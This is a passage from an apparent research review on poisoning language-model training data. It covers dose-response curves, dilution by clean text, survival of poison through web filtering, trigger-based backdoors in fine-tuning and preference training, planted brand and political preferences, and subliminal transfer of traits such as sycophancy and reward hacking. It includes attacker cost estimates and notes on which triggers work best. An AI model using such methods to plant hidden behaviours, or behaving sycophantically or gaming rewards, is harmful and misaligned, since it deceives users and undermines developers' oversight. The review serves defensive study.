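These percentages understate how closely the answers follow the data, because typically 25% to 35% of responses gave neither answer. When 10% of the training statements were false, the 3-billion-parameter model answered falsely 8% of the time and correctly 64% of the time, so 11% of the responses that gave either answer were false. That share was roughly 40% when half the statements were false, and around 75% or more when 90% were. The model seems to approximately reproduce the proportions in its training data, rather than switch to the false answer at a threshold.

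The match isn't perfect, since more than a third of responses still didn't give the false answer at a ratio of 1.0, with no true statements left. Damage from training on such a narrow set may explain some of this. After about 1,000 steps, the models began to produce fragments and repeated phrases when asked to explain their false answers.

In individual runs, preferences stayed stable over many checkpoints and then moved quickly to the false answer, although scoring each fact as right or wrong can make a gradual shift look like a jump. At a ratio of 1.0, a shift was visible after about 1,000 training steps. Churina and colleagues equate this with 100,000 tokens, but their batches of four texts, each up to 256 tokens long, allow for up to about a million. Those steps contain 4,000 statements, or about 77 for each fact.

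The choice of fact mattered as well as the dose. The margins had a standard deviation of 3 to 6 across facts, so the model still got many facts right when the average margin was −1.5. When Churina and colleagues ranked the facts in nine set-ups with different model sizes, poison ratios and learning rates, the same questions kept appearing at the extremes. The question about the fastest animal was in the same extreme group of five every time.

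Studies disagree about which kinds of facts are more vulnerable. Churina and colleagues report that concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones. Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, found that false facts took hold more easily on rarely covered subjects. The disagreement may be partly due to differences in what the studies measured. A model usually starts with a larger margin in favour of the correct answer on a common fact, so the margin can fall a long way before the answer changes.

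### Which clean text competes

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) provides the cleanest test of how models handle conflicting answers to the same question. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on math problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent rule, the models gave the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8% of the two solutions' combined probability. Most of the shortfall from 50% came from the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. Among solutions of equal length, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%. The models therefore roughly reproduced the one-to-one mixture in the training data and did not favor the correct solution for being true.

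Random errors did worse. In the largest of these models, which had 86 million parameters, the correct solution received 59.0% of the probability when compared against every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. Poison that repeats the same claim is consistent, so it should usually avoid this disadvantage. But consistency doesn't always make a falsehood as probable as the truth. Krestnikov found one consistent false rule for which the correct solution still received 55.6% of the probability.

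Tian and Rizoiu tested how a mixture of true and false statements about capitals affects models that had already learned the true ones. Their training sets kept 465 true statements about each targeted capital and added either 500 or 1,000 false ones, so 52% or 68% of the text on that subject was false. The smallest model ranked the false capital above the true one in 18 of 33 cases at 52% and in every case at 68%.

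The formula predicts this steep rise when the test records only which answer is more probable. A model that reproduced a mixture of 500 to 465 would favour the false capital by ln(500/465), or 0.07 nats, so small variations between countries would determine which capital was more probable. At 1,000 to 465, the margin would be 0.77 nats, and the false capital would nearly always be more probable. The margins that Tian and Rizoiu measured at the lower dose average about +0.10 nats per token over the 33 cases, close to the predicted 0.07, even though the models initially favoured the true capital strongly.

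The formula gives this result only if we count the statements in the new training set and ignore the original pretraining data, which must have included the true capitals many times. This suggests that in continued training, a few hundred recent statements can outweigh a much larger number of old ones. An attacker who poisons an update would compete mainly with the clean text in that update, an advantage that poison scattered throughout pretraining lacks.

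Tian and Rizoiu also trained poisoned models for another 2,048 steps on different kinds of clean text. When the text left out the targeted countries, the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. When it consisted of true statements about those countries, the models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons. This is the most direct evidence for the claim about competition, because only clean text about the targeted countries reversed the preference.

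Planting a belief about a subject with little clean text should then take only a small share of the corpus. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts falsely said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for a range of offences and charged 24 for allegedly lighting fires on purpose.

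The false posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens, compared with about 35% for the false capitals at the higher dose. Models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, while the count was 1 of 36 after neutral text and 3 of 36 after corrected versions of the posts. In a single run with a quarter of the dose, the false claim appeared in 6 of 12 answers, about as often as in the matching run at full dose. The training data probably contained little else about these police figures, so even the smaller dose may have been a large share of the text on that subject.

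Alber, Yang and colleagues, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced a small part of a training set with false medical claims. According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, replacing 0.001% of the training data increased harmful completions by 4.8% and did not change results on standard benchmarks. The supplement to Alber and Yang's study counts medical terms in the training text. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most frequent, and the names of specific medications were among the rarest. The same 0.001% could therefore be a trivial share of the text on strokes but most of the text on a rarely mentioned drug.

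Together, these experiments support a narrower claim than the original one. Clean text that answers the same question competes with an always-on preference, and a trigger that never occurs in clean text avoids that competition. Text that only mentions the same brand seems to compete weakly, if at all, which would explain why the number of poisoned tokens predicts Graf and colleagues' results so well.

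Even a model that favours a planted falsehood in direct comparisons may not express that preference in other uses. Tian and Rizoiu tested eight models after training with 1,000 false statements per capital, and all eight favoured the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons. In a guessing game, each model then answered seven yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained the capital, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule picked the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than for the controls.

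### How much poison reaches the training set

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training set. Someone who posted it on the web would lose most of it before training starts. Graf and colleagues estimated the losses for comments on web pages. About 3.4% of pages in a large web crawl had a comment section. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives the overall success rate of 0.13% mentioned earlier. A comment that is already on a page has about a 4% chance of reaching the training set.

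The filters removed almost 95% of the poisoned pages, but they discarded clean pages with comments at nearly the same rate. Pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time, and pages with ordinary comments passed 7.2% of the time. Filtering therefore lowered the ratio of poisoned pages to ordinary pages with comments by only about a quarter.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar result for three published sets of poisoned data, which survived several filtering pipelines at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for their clean counterparts. The poison's content can matter more later, when some developers use a language model to rewrite their web text. Graf and colleagues found that about two thirds of planted claims survived such rewriting in meaningful form, but the gibberish used for triggered attacks did not.

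Graf and colleagues base their estimate of an attacker's effort on the 250 documents that were enough for a triggered behaviour. At a success rate of 0.13%, getting that many documents through would take about 190,000 attempts. An always-on preference would probably take far more. Their planted comments average 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. The smallest amount of poisoned text they tested in their 1.3-billion-parameter model was 520,000 tokens, which shifted the model's preference by 11 points before fine-tuning. That amount equals about 10,000 surviving comments, which would take about 8 million attempts, and the effect mostly disappeared after fine-tuning.

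## Making a fine-tuned model favour or disparage a named entity

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues had planted in pretraining. Poison in the fine-tuning data itself doesn't have to survive that step. Fine-tuning sets are also small enough that a hundred poisoned examples can make up a few percent of the data.

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* demonstrated this in 2023 with versions of T5, a family of open language models from Google. Each model was trained for ten epochs on ten classification tasks, five on sentiment and five on toxicity. Each task had about 500 examples, so 100 poisoned examples made up about 2% of the training data. The poisoned examples mentioned James Bond and carried the favourable label. To test the models, the researchers inserted James Bond's name into negative or toxic texts from thirteen other tasks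 and counted how often the model gave them the favourable label.

With 100 mislabelled examples, a model with 3 billion parameters misjudged 92.8% of the test texts. Correctly labelled examples, which would pass a human check, had a weaker effect: the model misjudged 55.6% of the texts with 100 examples, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400. These figures include any texts that a clean model would also have misjudged. They also depend on the length of training. After two epochs, the model with 100 mislabelled examples misjudged only 21.4%.

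The results varied widely between runs. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the team saw a mostly rising dose-response curve only after averaging three runs. In a second experiment, the team used 756 poisoned examples to train a model to fail at any task when the name appeared. When these examples were spread over 18 of the training tasks, inserting the name lowered the average test score by 43.5 points in one run and 8.0 in another. It lowered a clean model's score by 8.1 points, because inserting a name spoils some questions. A researcher who had done only the second run would have placed the threshold above 756 examples.

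### Twenty-two models and four targets

Preference training can also be poisoned. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) did this to 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 training prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and poisoned 3% of these pairs, or about 4,800. In each poisoned pair, the prompt ended with the trigger "What do you think?" and the preferred answer mentioned a target. The target was Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They then trained the models on the data for one epoch with DPO.

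The main score, called attack success, is

f(trigger) − f(clean),

where f(trigger) is the share of the poisoned model's answers to triggered prompts that mention the target, and f(clean) is the share for a clean control. For example, Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla in 485 of 8,552 answers after poisoning, and its clean control did so in 5. The score is 5.67% − 0.06%, or 5.61 points.

The poison mainly trained Llama-3-8B to mention Tesla, not necessarily to praise it. Fu and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on the answers that mentioned the company, and it rated 46% as positive, 41% as neutral and 13% as negative.

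At the same 3% dose, the average score over the four targets ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Scores for a single model could also differ widely between targets, as with Llama-2-7B, which scored 95.9 for Trump and 4.3 for Tesla. The tables don't report repeated runs, so some of these gaps could be due to chance.

Fu and colleagues' counts give little support to their suggestion that the differences between targets may be related to how often clean models mention them. Clean models mentioned Trump about 29 times in 8,552 answers and Starbucks about once, but the average score across the 22 models was 31 for Trump and 34 for Starbucks. Tesla, which clean models mentioned about five times, averaged 16.

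A second score, stealthiness, measures whether the poisoned model behaves normally without the trigger. It is 100% minus the absolute difference between the untriggered mention rate and the clean control's rate. Most models scored above 98%, which Fu and colleagues take as evidence that the trigger controls the behaviour. But a model that hardly learned the behaviour will also score close to 100%. Yi-1.5-9B scored 98.6% when the target was Trump, but its mention rate rose by 1.8 points with the trigger and 1.4 without it, so the trigger made almost no difference. In Llama-2-13B, the mention rate for Tesla rose by 11.1 points with the trigger and 8.9 without it.

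In these two models, the planted preference barely depended on the trigger, although every poisoned example contained one. The trigger made much more difference where the poison worked well. Qwen-1.5-14B mentioned Tesla 64.8 percentage points more often with the trigger and only about half a percentage point more often without it.

The wording of the trigger mattered too. With Tesla as the target, using an out-of-place command word as the trigger instead of the question raised Llama-3-8B's score from 5.6 to 96.6. Using "please" raised it only to 6.7. This fits the explanation for why clean data dilutes triggered behaviours so little. People often write "please" in ordinary prompts, so the clean pairs contain many examples of the word without the planted behaviour.

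### A dose-response relation without a threshold

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned fraction from 0.01% to 5% of pairs, and they report a log-linear relation between the fraction and how often the model mentions the target. They fitted formulas of the form

ln f = a × r + b,

where f is the mention rate and r is the poisoned fraction. For Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla, a is 153.99 and b is −7.36. Every additional percentage point of poison therefore multiplies the mention rate by about 4.7. The paper writes "log" without giving a base, but only the natural logarithm gives plausible mention rates at a dose of zero.

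The table compares the fitted formulas with the rates from the main experiment.

| Model and target | Formula at 0% | Formula at 3% | Measured at 3% | Formula at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, Tesla | 0.07% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 8% |
| Phi-2, Trump | 0.34% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B, Tesla | 0.06% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B, Trump | 0.78% | 189% | 86% | 7,300% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, Tesla | 0.06% | 6.5% | 65% | 140% |
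| Qwen-1.5-14B, Trump | 0.30% | 71% | 83% | 2,700% |

The formulas work well where the effect is weak. For Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla, the formula is wrong by a factor of ten at a 3% dose, even though the reported R² (the share of the variation in ln f that the line accounts for) is 0.97. If the dose experiment used separate training runs, part of the gap could be variation between runs. Three of the six formulas give impossible rates above 100% at a 5% dose, which is within the tested range.

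An exponential relation can hold only while the rate is low. The log-linear relation is probably the lower part of an S-shaped logistic curve, in which ln(f / (1 − f)) rises linearly with the dose. This curve looks almost the same as the fitted formula at low rates, then levels off below 100%.

That lower part has no natural threshold because, according to the formula for Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla, any amount of poison raises the mention rate. The expression threshold therefore depends entirely on the level a researcher chooses.

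The smallest detectable dose depends on the noise. The formula predicts 5.4 mentions of Tesla in 8,552 answers at zero dose and 6.3 with 0.1% of pairs (about 160) poisoned, a difference too small to detect in a sample of this size. If sampling were the only source of noise, the poisoned model would differ from a clean control by two standard deviations at a dose of about 0.6%. With a hundred times as many answers from each model, a dose of about 0.08% would be enough. In practice, two training runs also differ by chance, and collecting more answers from the same two models doesn't reduce that difference.

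Fu and colleagues' formula implies that very small doses of poison have little effect, which is nearly the opposite of their conclusion that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model's behaviour. An exponential curve is almost flat near zero, so the first tenth of a percentage point of poison raises the mention rate very little, and the last percentage point accounts for most of the rise. Small doses would matter much more if the mention rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of the dose, a relation that people also call log-linear.

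### Example answers, comparisons and reward models

Fu and colleagues found that the same kind of poison was more effective in supervised fine-tuning data than in preference data. Moving it to fine-tuning raised the average score from 3.6 to 86.4 for Phi-2, from 42.5 to 95.3 for Llama-3-8B, and from 81.9 to 96.7 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Testing only preference training would have made Phi-2 look nearly immune.

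This is probably because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write the poisoned answer word for word, whereas DPO only raises that answer's probability relative to the rejected one. The two answers differ in many ways besides the mention of Tesla, so the model can raise this relative probability without becoming likely to write "Tesla".

In older methods of preference training, the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The language model then writes its own answers and learns, by reinforcement learning, to write ones that the reward model scores highly. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) attacked this process to make a model comply with harmful requests when given a trigger word. They needed to poison roughly 5% of the preference data, a high threshold compared with most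 later results.

The reward model may have raised that threshold. The language model never trains on the poisoned answers, so it can learn the planted behaviour only through the reward model's scores. The reward model first has to learn to score the behaviour highly when the trigger is present, and the language model then has to produce the behaviour on its own before it can receive the higher score. If a model mentions Tesla in 5 of 8,552 answers, reinforcement learning will rarely have a mention to reward. Developers also usually penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, which would weaken the effect further.

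The 5% threshold can't be attributed to the reward model alone, because the planted behaviour was also harder to learn than mentioning a brand. Safety data trains a model to refuse harmful requests, but nothing in ordinary data trains it to avoid mentioning Tesla. Difficulty alone can't explain the threshold either, since Souly and colleagues planted the same kind of compliance with about 20 examples in supervised fine-tuning. Poisoning also doesn't always succeed without a separate reward model. DPO doesn't use one, and at 3% poisoned data, half of the 22 models still scored about 4 points or less for Tesla.

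### What the target itself contributes

*PoisonForge* varies the target more systematically. Its poison uses a task as the trigger instead of a phrase. In the main experiment, the task is writing a poem from a title. Each of 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, was trained for six epochs on ten poisoned poems and 1,000 clean examples of other tasks. The expression rate is the share of new poems that contain the target.

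The average rate across all models and targets was 38.8%. Among the design choices, the number of mentions in each poisoned poem made the largest difference. The average rate was 26.0% when each poem mentioned a fixed word once and 57.7% when each mentioned it five times. Both cases used ten poisoned poems, so the number of examples doesn't reflect the fivefold difference in how often the word appeared in them.

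The target could be a fixed word, such as "1997", or any member of a category, such as any year from 1970 to 2025. For years, the category worked better, although it seems harder to learn from ten examples. With five mentions per poem, the rate was 77.9% for any year and 64.5% for 1997. The poisoned poems contained only seven different years, but the models wrote an average of 39, so they had learned to include a year rather than just repeat those in the poison.

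The result was reversed for people's names. A fixed name appeared in 50.4% of poems, while a name from a list of 86 appeared in 12.7%. In the second case, the models mostly repeated the two or three names from the poisoned poems. *PoisonForge* attributes the reversal to years being a small, well-defined set, unlike names.

These rates are hard to compare because *PoisonForge* doesn't subtract how often a clean control model mentions the targets in poems. Many poems contain "birds", the fixed animal word, even without poisoning, but few would mention Guatemala, the fixed location. Before fine-tuning, the models never mentioned the targets on unrelated tasks, but this doesn't show how often they would in poems. *PoisonForge* also finds higher success rates for words that are more common on the web, though part of that correlation may reflect how often a clean model would have written them.

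Longer answers were harder to poison. With a single mention of a fixed word, the average rate fell from 33.7% for texts of 100 words to 26.0% at 500 words and 11.4% at 1,000. For names it fell from 31.4% to 2.4%. *PoisonForge* attributes this to dilution, because the target makes up a smaller part of a longer text.

A follow-up experiment with Qwen-2-7B suggests that the word's position matters as well as dilution. When the poisoned texts were 1,000 words long and "1997" could appear anywhere, the rate was 13.2%. It rose to 45.6% when the word always appeared in the first fifth of the text and to 32.2% when it always appeared in the last fifth. The word made up the same share of the text each time, so a predictable position probably makes the rule easier to learn. The rate also didn't fall steadily with length in this model. For "1997" without a fixed position, it was 35.1% at 100 words,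 4.4% at 500 and 13.2% at 1,000.

*PoisonForge* increased the poison count in only one small comparison, which used Qwen-2-7B and a task that asks for a story based on given facts. Raising the count from 10 to 20 increased the average rate over eight settings from 6.9% to 14.3%. The change varied widely between settings. With five mentions per story, the rate for one fixed name rose from 4.8% to 28.6%, while the rate for a fixed location with one mention fell from 19.6% to 9.0%.

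The training method had a larger effect than any of these choices. The average rate was 43.1% in three models trained with LoRA, and 4.7% when all the weights could change. *PoisonForge* suggests that LoRA concentrates the poison's influence in fewer weights. But the LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, and Souly and colleagues found that the learning rate alone can change the number of poisoned examples needed severalfold. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference is due to LoRA itself.

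### Learning to disparage a politician

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on data meant to plant a hostile view of Joe Biden. They imagined a company that fine-tunes a model on news articles without noticing that the articles lean to one side. Each training set had 5,000 examples. Most were passages from books, and 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were questions about Biden with answers in the style of a Fox News personality. At 2%, the model saw 100 poisoned examples five times each.

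This preference concerns one subject and needs no trigger. The passages from books presumably contain almost nothing about Biden, so there was little clean text to counteract the poisoned examples.

To measure the preference, the team asked each model 50 new questions about Biden, and GPT-4o mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 for how favourable, specific and persuasive they were. The score is

(3 − favourable) × (specific + persuasive) / 20,

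with the sign chosen so that 1 is the most hostile answer possible, 0 is neutral and −1 is the most favourable. A somewhat unfavourable answer with ratings of 4 for both specificity and persuasiveness gets 0.4. Bowen and colleagues then subtract the model's score before fine-tuning.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which the team trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, came close to the maximum score after five epochs. OpenAI checks some fine-tuned models for harmful behaviour before customers can use them, but the check performed badly in this experiment. It blocked the GPT-4o model trained only on passages from books, and allowed all four that were also trained on the hostile answers. It blocked every version of GPT-4o mini that it checked, including the one trained without poisoned data.

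### Whether larger models need less poison

Bowen and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how model size affects poisoning. They trained 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, then estimated how the learned score changes with the logarithm of the parameter count, controlling for model family and poisoned fraction.

After five epochs, the slope for the hostile view of Biden was 0.040, with a standard error of 0.017. If the slope is based on the natural logarithm of parameter count, a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 0.09 higher, and the largest model scores about 0.15 higher than the smallest. These differences are modest on a scale from −1 to 1. After one epoch, the slope was 0.021, which could easily have arisen by chance.

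Larger models might have an advantage only at high doses. To check this, the team ran a second regression with an interaction between model size and poisoned fraction:

score = α + β₁ ln N + β₂ ln p + β₃ (ln N × ln p),

where N is the number of parameters, p is the poisoned fraction, and α is specific to each model family. The effect of size is then β₁ + β₃ ln p, so it depends on the dose unless β₃ is zero. A positive β₃ would mean that size matters less at low doses, and a negative one that it matters more.

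For the Biden data, β₃ was +0.048 after one epoch and −0.064 after five, both statistically significant. After five epochs, the slope for size was therefore about 0.09 higher at 0.5% poison than at 2%, a difference more than twice the average slope. By the end of training, size apparently mattered mainly at the lowest poison rates.

An S-shaped dose-response curve could produce this change of sign. Early in training, low doses have little effect on models of any size, so a larger model's faster learning shows only at higher doses. Later, the higher doses bring all the models near their maximum, so the models differ only at lower doses. Bowen and colleagues treat the analysis as exploratory. In their two other experiments, on harmful requests and insecure code, they found no lasting interaction.

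At a given dose, larger models in this experiment tended to learn the planted view more strongly, which suggests they would need less poison for the same effect. How much less is unknown, since the lowest dose above zero was 25 examples and the regression doesn't give an expression threshold for any model.

Gemma-2 was an exception, as its larger versions learned the hostile view less strongly. Bowen and colleagues put the probability of a reversed trend above 99.9%, even after correcting for having picked out the most unusual family. They suggest that the developer's use of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a larger one) might be responsible, or that the smallest version is unusually vulnerable.

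Fu and colleagues found a mixed pattern and concluded that larger size doesn't inherently protect a model. *PoisonForge* reports no significant correlation between model size and poisoning success across its 864 settings. Both results pool or compare model families that differ in many ways besides size, so looking at each family separately is useful. The table gives the average score over four targets for Fu and colleagues, and the average expression rate on poems for *PoisonForge*.

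| Family | Source | Result by number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | Fu and colleagues | 8 (0.5B), 29 (1.5B), 16 (3B), 31 (7B), 78 (14B), 54 (32B) |
| Qwen-1.5 | Fu and colleagues | 37 (4B), 82 (14B) |
| OLMo | Fu and colleagues | 10 (1B), 15 (7B) |
| Llama-2 | Fu and colleagues | 67 (7B), 12 (13B) |
| Yi-1.5 | Fu and colleagues | 2.3 (6B), 0.7 (9B) |
| Gemma-2 | Fu and colleagues | 11 (2B), 9 (9B) |
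| Qwen-2 | *PoisonForge* | 30 (3B), 37 (7B), 52 (14B), 48 (32B) |
| Qwen-3 | *PoisonForge* | 34 (4B), 47 (8B) |
| Gemma-2 | *PoisonForge* | 38 (2B), 36 (9B) |

Success generally rises with model size in the Qwen families, although it peaks at 14 billion parameters in both series that include a 32-billion-parameter model. In Gemma-2, success falls slightly with size in both experiments, while Bowen and colleagues found a much clearer decline. Overall, the results are closer to those of Bowen and colleagues than the summaries of the other two papers suggest, but Llama-2 is a large exception.

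The effect of model size depends on the planted behaviour. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, the 3-billion-parameter model misjudged texts about James Bond more than twice as often as the 770-million-parameter model. When the aim was instead to make the model fail at any task, the name lowered the smallest model's score by 36.9 points, compared with 25.0 points for the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters.

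Bowen and colleagues used one learning rate for open models of every size, as did Fu and colleagues. A rate that suits a small model may be too high or too low for a large one, so the learning rate could account for some of the apparent effect of size. Size is also a poor guide to how vulnerable a particular model is. Among the ten models with 6 to 9 billion parameters that Fu and colleagues tested, average scores ranged from 0.7 to 66.9.

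## Preferences passed on by data that never states them

In the fine-tuning experiments with James Bond, Tesla and Joe Biden, every poisoned example named the target. A preference can also spread through data that never mentions it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), since published in *Nature*, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a liking for owls spread through lists of numbers.

### A liking for owls in lists of numbers

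The researchers start with two copies of the same model. They give one copy, the teacher, a preference for owls, either by fine-tuning it or with a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation). They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and they discard any answer that isn't a plain list. Then they fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the remaining answers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names the owl more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

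Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes a version of the experiment in which the teacher gave malicious answers. Students trained on its number lists became more likely to give dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that some meaningful references to the trait stayed in the data. Cloud replies that even the model that wrote the lists does no better than chance at matching numbers to traits.

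The teacher and the student have to start from the same model or very similar ones. A Qwen student learned almost nothing from data written by GPT-4o, as Draganov and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

A simplified argument shows why a shared start helps. Suppose fine-tuning has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, and that a model's outputs change in proportion to small changes in its weights, with the matrix J giving the proportions. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the untrained student's by JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

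Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at worst sideways, and those weights also produce the liking for owls. Between two models with different starting points, the weights don't correspond in this way. The argument doesn't say how many lists it takes, and it doesn't cover a teacher with a system prompt, whose weights haven't changed at all.

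The strength of the effect varies a lot. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* found that a leaning towards one answer letter in multiple-choice questions passed to the student in seven of eight models. The shifts ranged from under 0.2 percentage points to roughly 10. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect is strong and consistent in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service but much less consistent in open models. In that paper's experiments, leaving out the chat template (the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's) removed the effect.

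The prompts in the training data can matter as much as the amount of poisoned data. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reproduced the owl experiment with GPT-4.1 and about 30,000 lists. When the student's training examples included a system prompt that mentioned owls, the student didn't develop a general liking for them. Even a prompt about hating owls prevented the preference, but a prompt about loving birds did not.

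Number lists and similar data can pass on more than preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that they can transfer better letter counting, a triggered behaviour and a tendency to hack in an agentic environment, though it finds the effect sensitive to the precise set-up.

### A vector that the student copies

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that does cover a teacher with a system prompt. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of values called activations. A steering vector is a fixed set of values that shifts the model's behaviour when added to the activations, for example towards liking cats.

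Blank and colleagues measured two such vectors. The teacher's vector is the average difference between the original model's activations under a prompt such as "You love cats" and its activations under a neutral prompt. The student's vector is the average change that fine-tuning on 10,000 lists made to the model's activations under the neutral prompt. During training, the student's vector came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's. In a student trained on clean lists, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

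Blank and colleagues then intervened on both vectors. When they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the lists, nearly all of the effect disappeared, even though the prompt about cats was still in place. Undoing the change along the student's vector after training removed over half of its liking for cats. The preference therefore seems to pass mainly, but not only, through the vector.

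On this account, a vector for liking cats also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in ways specific to that model. A student that is the same model fits the numbers better by adopting the vector, so it also comes to like cats. A different model would not fit them any better by doing so. When Blank and colleagues steered the open model OLMo-3 with its own vectors, it became worse at predicting the numbers that a steered Qwen model had written.

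The student copied even random vectors, which have no meaning and produced no recognisable trait. In those cases the poisoned data changed the model's internals without any effect that a researcher could see by asking the model questions.

Transfer also depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues found it with LoRA and an adaptive method such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. They found none in three models when all the weights could change, and none with plain gradient descent, which moves every weight in proportion to its gradient. Training all the weights may weaken the effect without preventing it, since Clarke and colleagues planted the switch to German in Gemma-3 this way, but in most of those runs the rate of switching fell back to 0% in later epochs.

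### Many weak correlations

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from a more general hypothesis. If s is a system prompt, p a user's prompt and r a response, they assume that

log Pr(r | s, p) ≈ ⟨ψ(p, r), φ(s)⟩,

where ψ and φ turn text into vectors of perhaps 10,000 numbers, and the brackets multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. An example is positively correlated with liking owls if its response becomes more probable when the system prompt asks the model to like owls. Almost any example has some small correlation, positive or negative, with any behaviour. Training on many examples with small positive correlations can then add up to a visible preference.

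Researchers trained models on the subset of ordinary preference data most correlated with a chosen behaviour. A dataset without any Spanish produced a model that answers in Spanish. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that training on such a subset strengthens the target trait more than training on a random subset of the same data.

Unlike the number lists, these subsets also pass the preference to students from other model families, presumably because the ordinary answers associated with a particular character vary less between models than the associated numbers do.

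The two accounts suggest different effects of dilution. Suppose the correlation between each poisoned example and the behaviour has mean μ and standard deviation σ. After n examples, the total push toward the behaviour is nμ, with random scatter of about σ√n, so the push exceeds the scatter once n is greater than (σ/μ)². If σ is 20 times μ, that takes just over 400 examples. Clean examples with an average correlation of zero add scatter but no opposing push, so the number of poisoned examples would matter most.

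In the vector account, clean lists counteract the poison. They come from a model without the vector, so a student that has learned the vector predicts them slightly worse, and training on them pulls the vector back towards zero. The sum of correlations leaves out this effect because it describes only the first update to an unchanged model.

### Targets the model already liked

Some preferences pass to the student far more easily than others. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that a student's preference for an animal correlated strongly with how well that animal's vector steered the original model (0.75 in Qwen2.5-7B). Neither steering nor training on the lists had any effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs.

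The peacock was an exception. Its vector steered the model well, but the student hadn't picked up the preference after two epochs. After ten, the student named peacocks about as often as the steered model did. A researcher who stopped at two epochs would have wrongly concluded that the preference couldn't be transferred.

A model's initial preference for a target may also affect how much the poisoned data shifts that preference. In an experiment with 30 public figures, Draganov and colleagues found that preferences tended to shift more for figures the model already liked, though the trend was noisy in the largest of their three models.

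Part of such a trend could come from measuring gains in percentage points. Suppose the poison multiplies the odds of naming any target by about 7.4. A target that the model names 1% of the time then rises to 7%, a gain of 6 percentage points, while one that it names 20% of the time rises to 65%, a gain of 45. To tell whether a liked target is really easier to promote, a researcher would have to compare changes in log-odds instead.

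The baseline can also shift with details of the prompt. In their own owl experiment, Clarke and colleagues noticed that the original model's rate of naming owls depends on the user name in the prompt. They therefore measured how much the rate rose for the trigger name and subtracted the average rise for other names.

### A jump at 250 lists

Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, asked whether the effect grows smoothly with the amount of poisoned data or jumps once that amount passes a threshold. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to correct users' false statements, and another to be sycophantic, which here means agreeing with those statements. On held-out questions, the second copy was sycophantic over 90% of the time.

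The sycophantic copy then wrote lists of 20 random numbers. The students began as copies of the model that corrects users. Vir and Bhatnagar trained them on 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 of these lists and no clean data. They trained control students on lists from the original GPT-2. The breaking point was the smallest number of lists at which a student's sycophancy rate exceeded the original GPT-2's by 5%.

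The sycophancy rate reached about 94% at 250 lists and stayed within about 10 points of that at larger doses. Vir and Bhatnagar call this a sharp phase transition. It is a coincidence that 250 documents also planted gibberish in much larger models, since the two experiments have almost nothing else in common.

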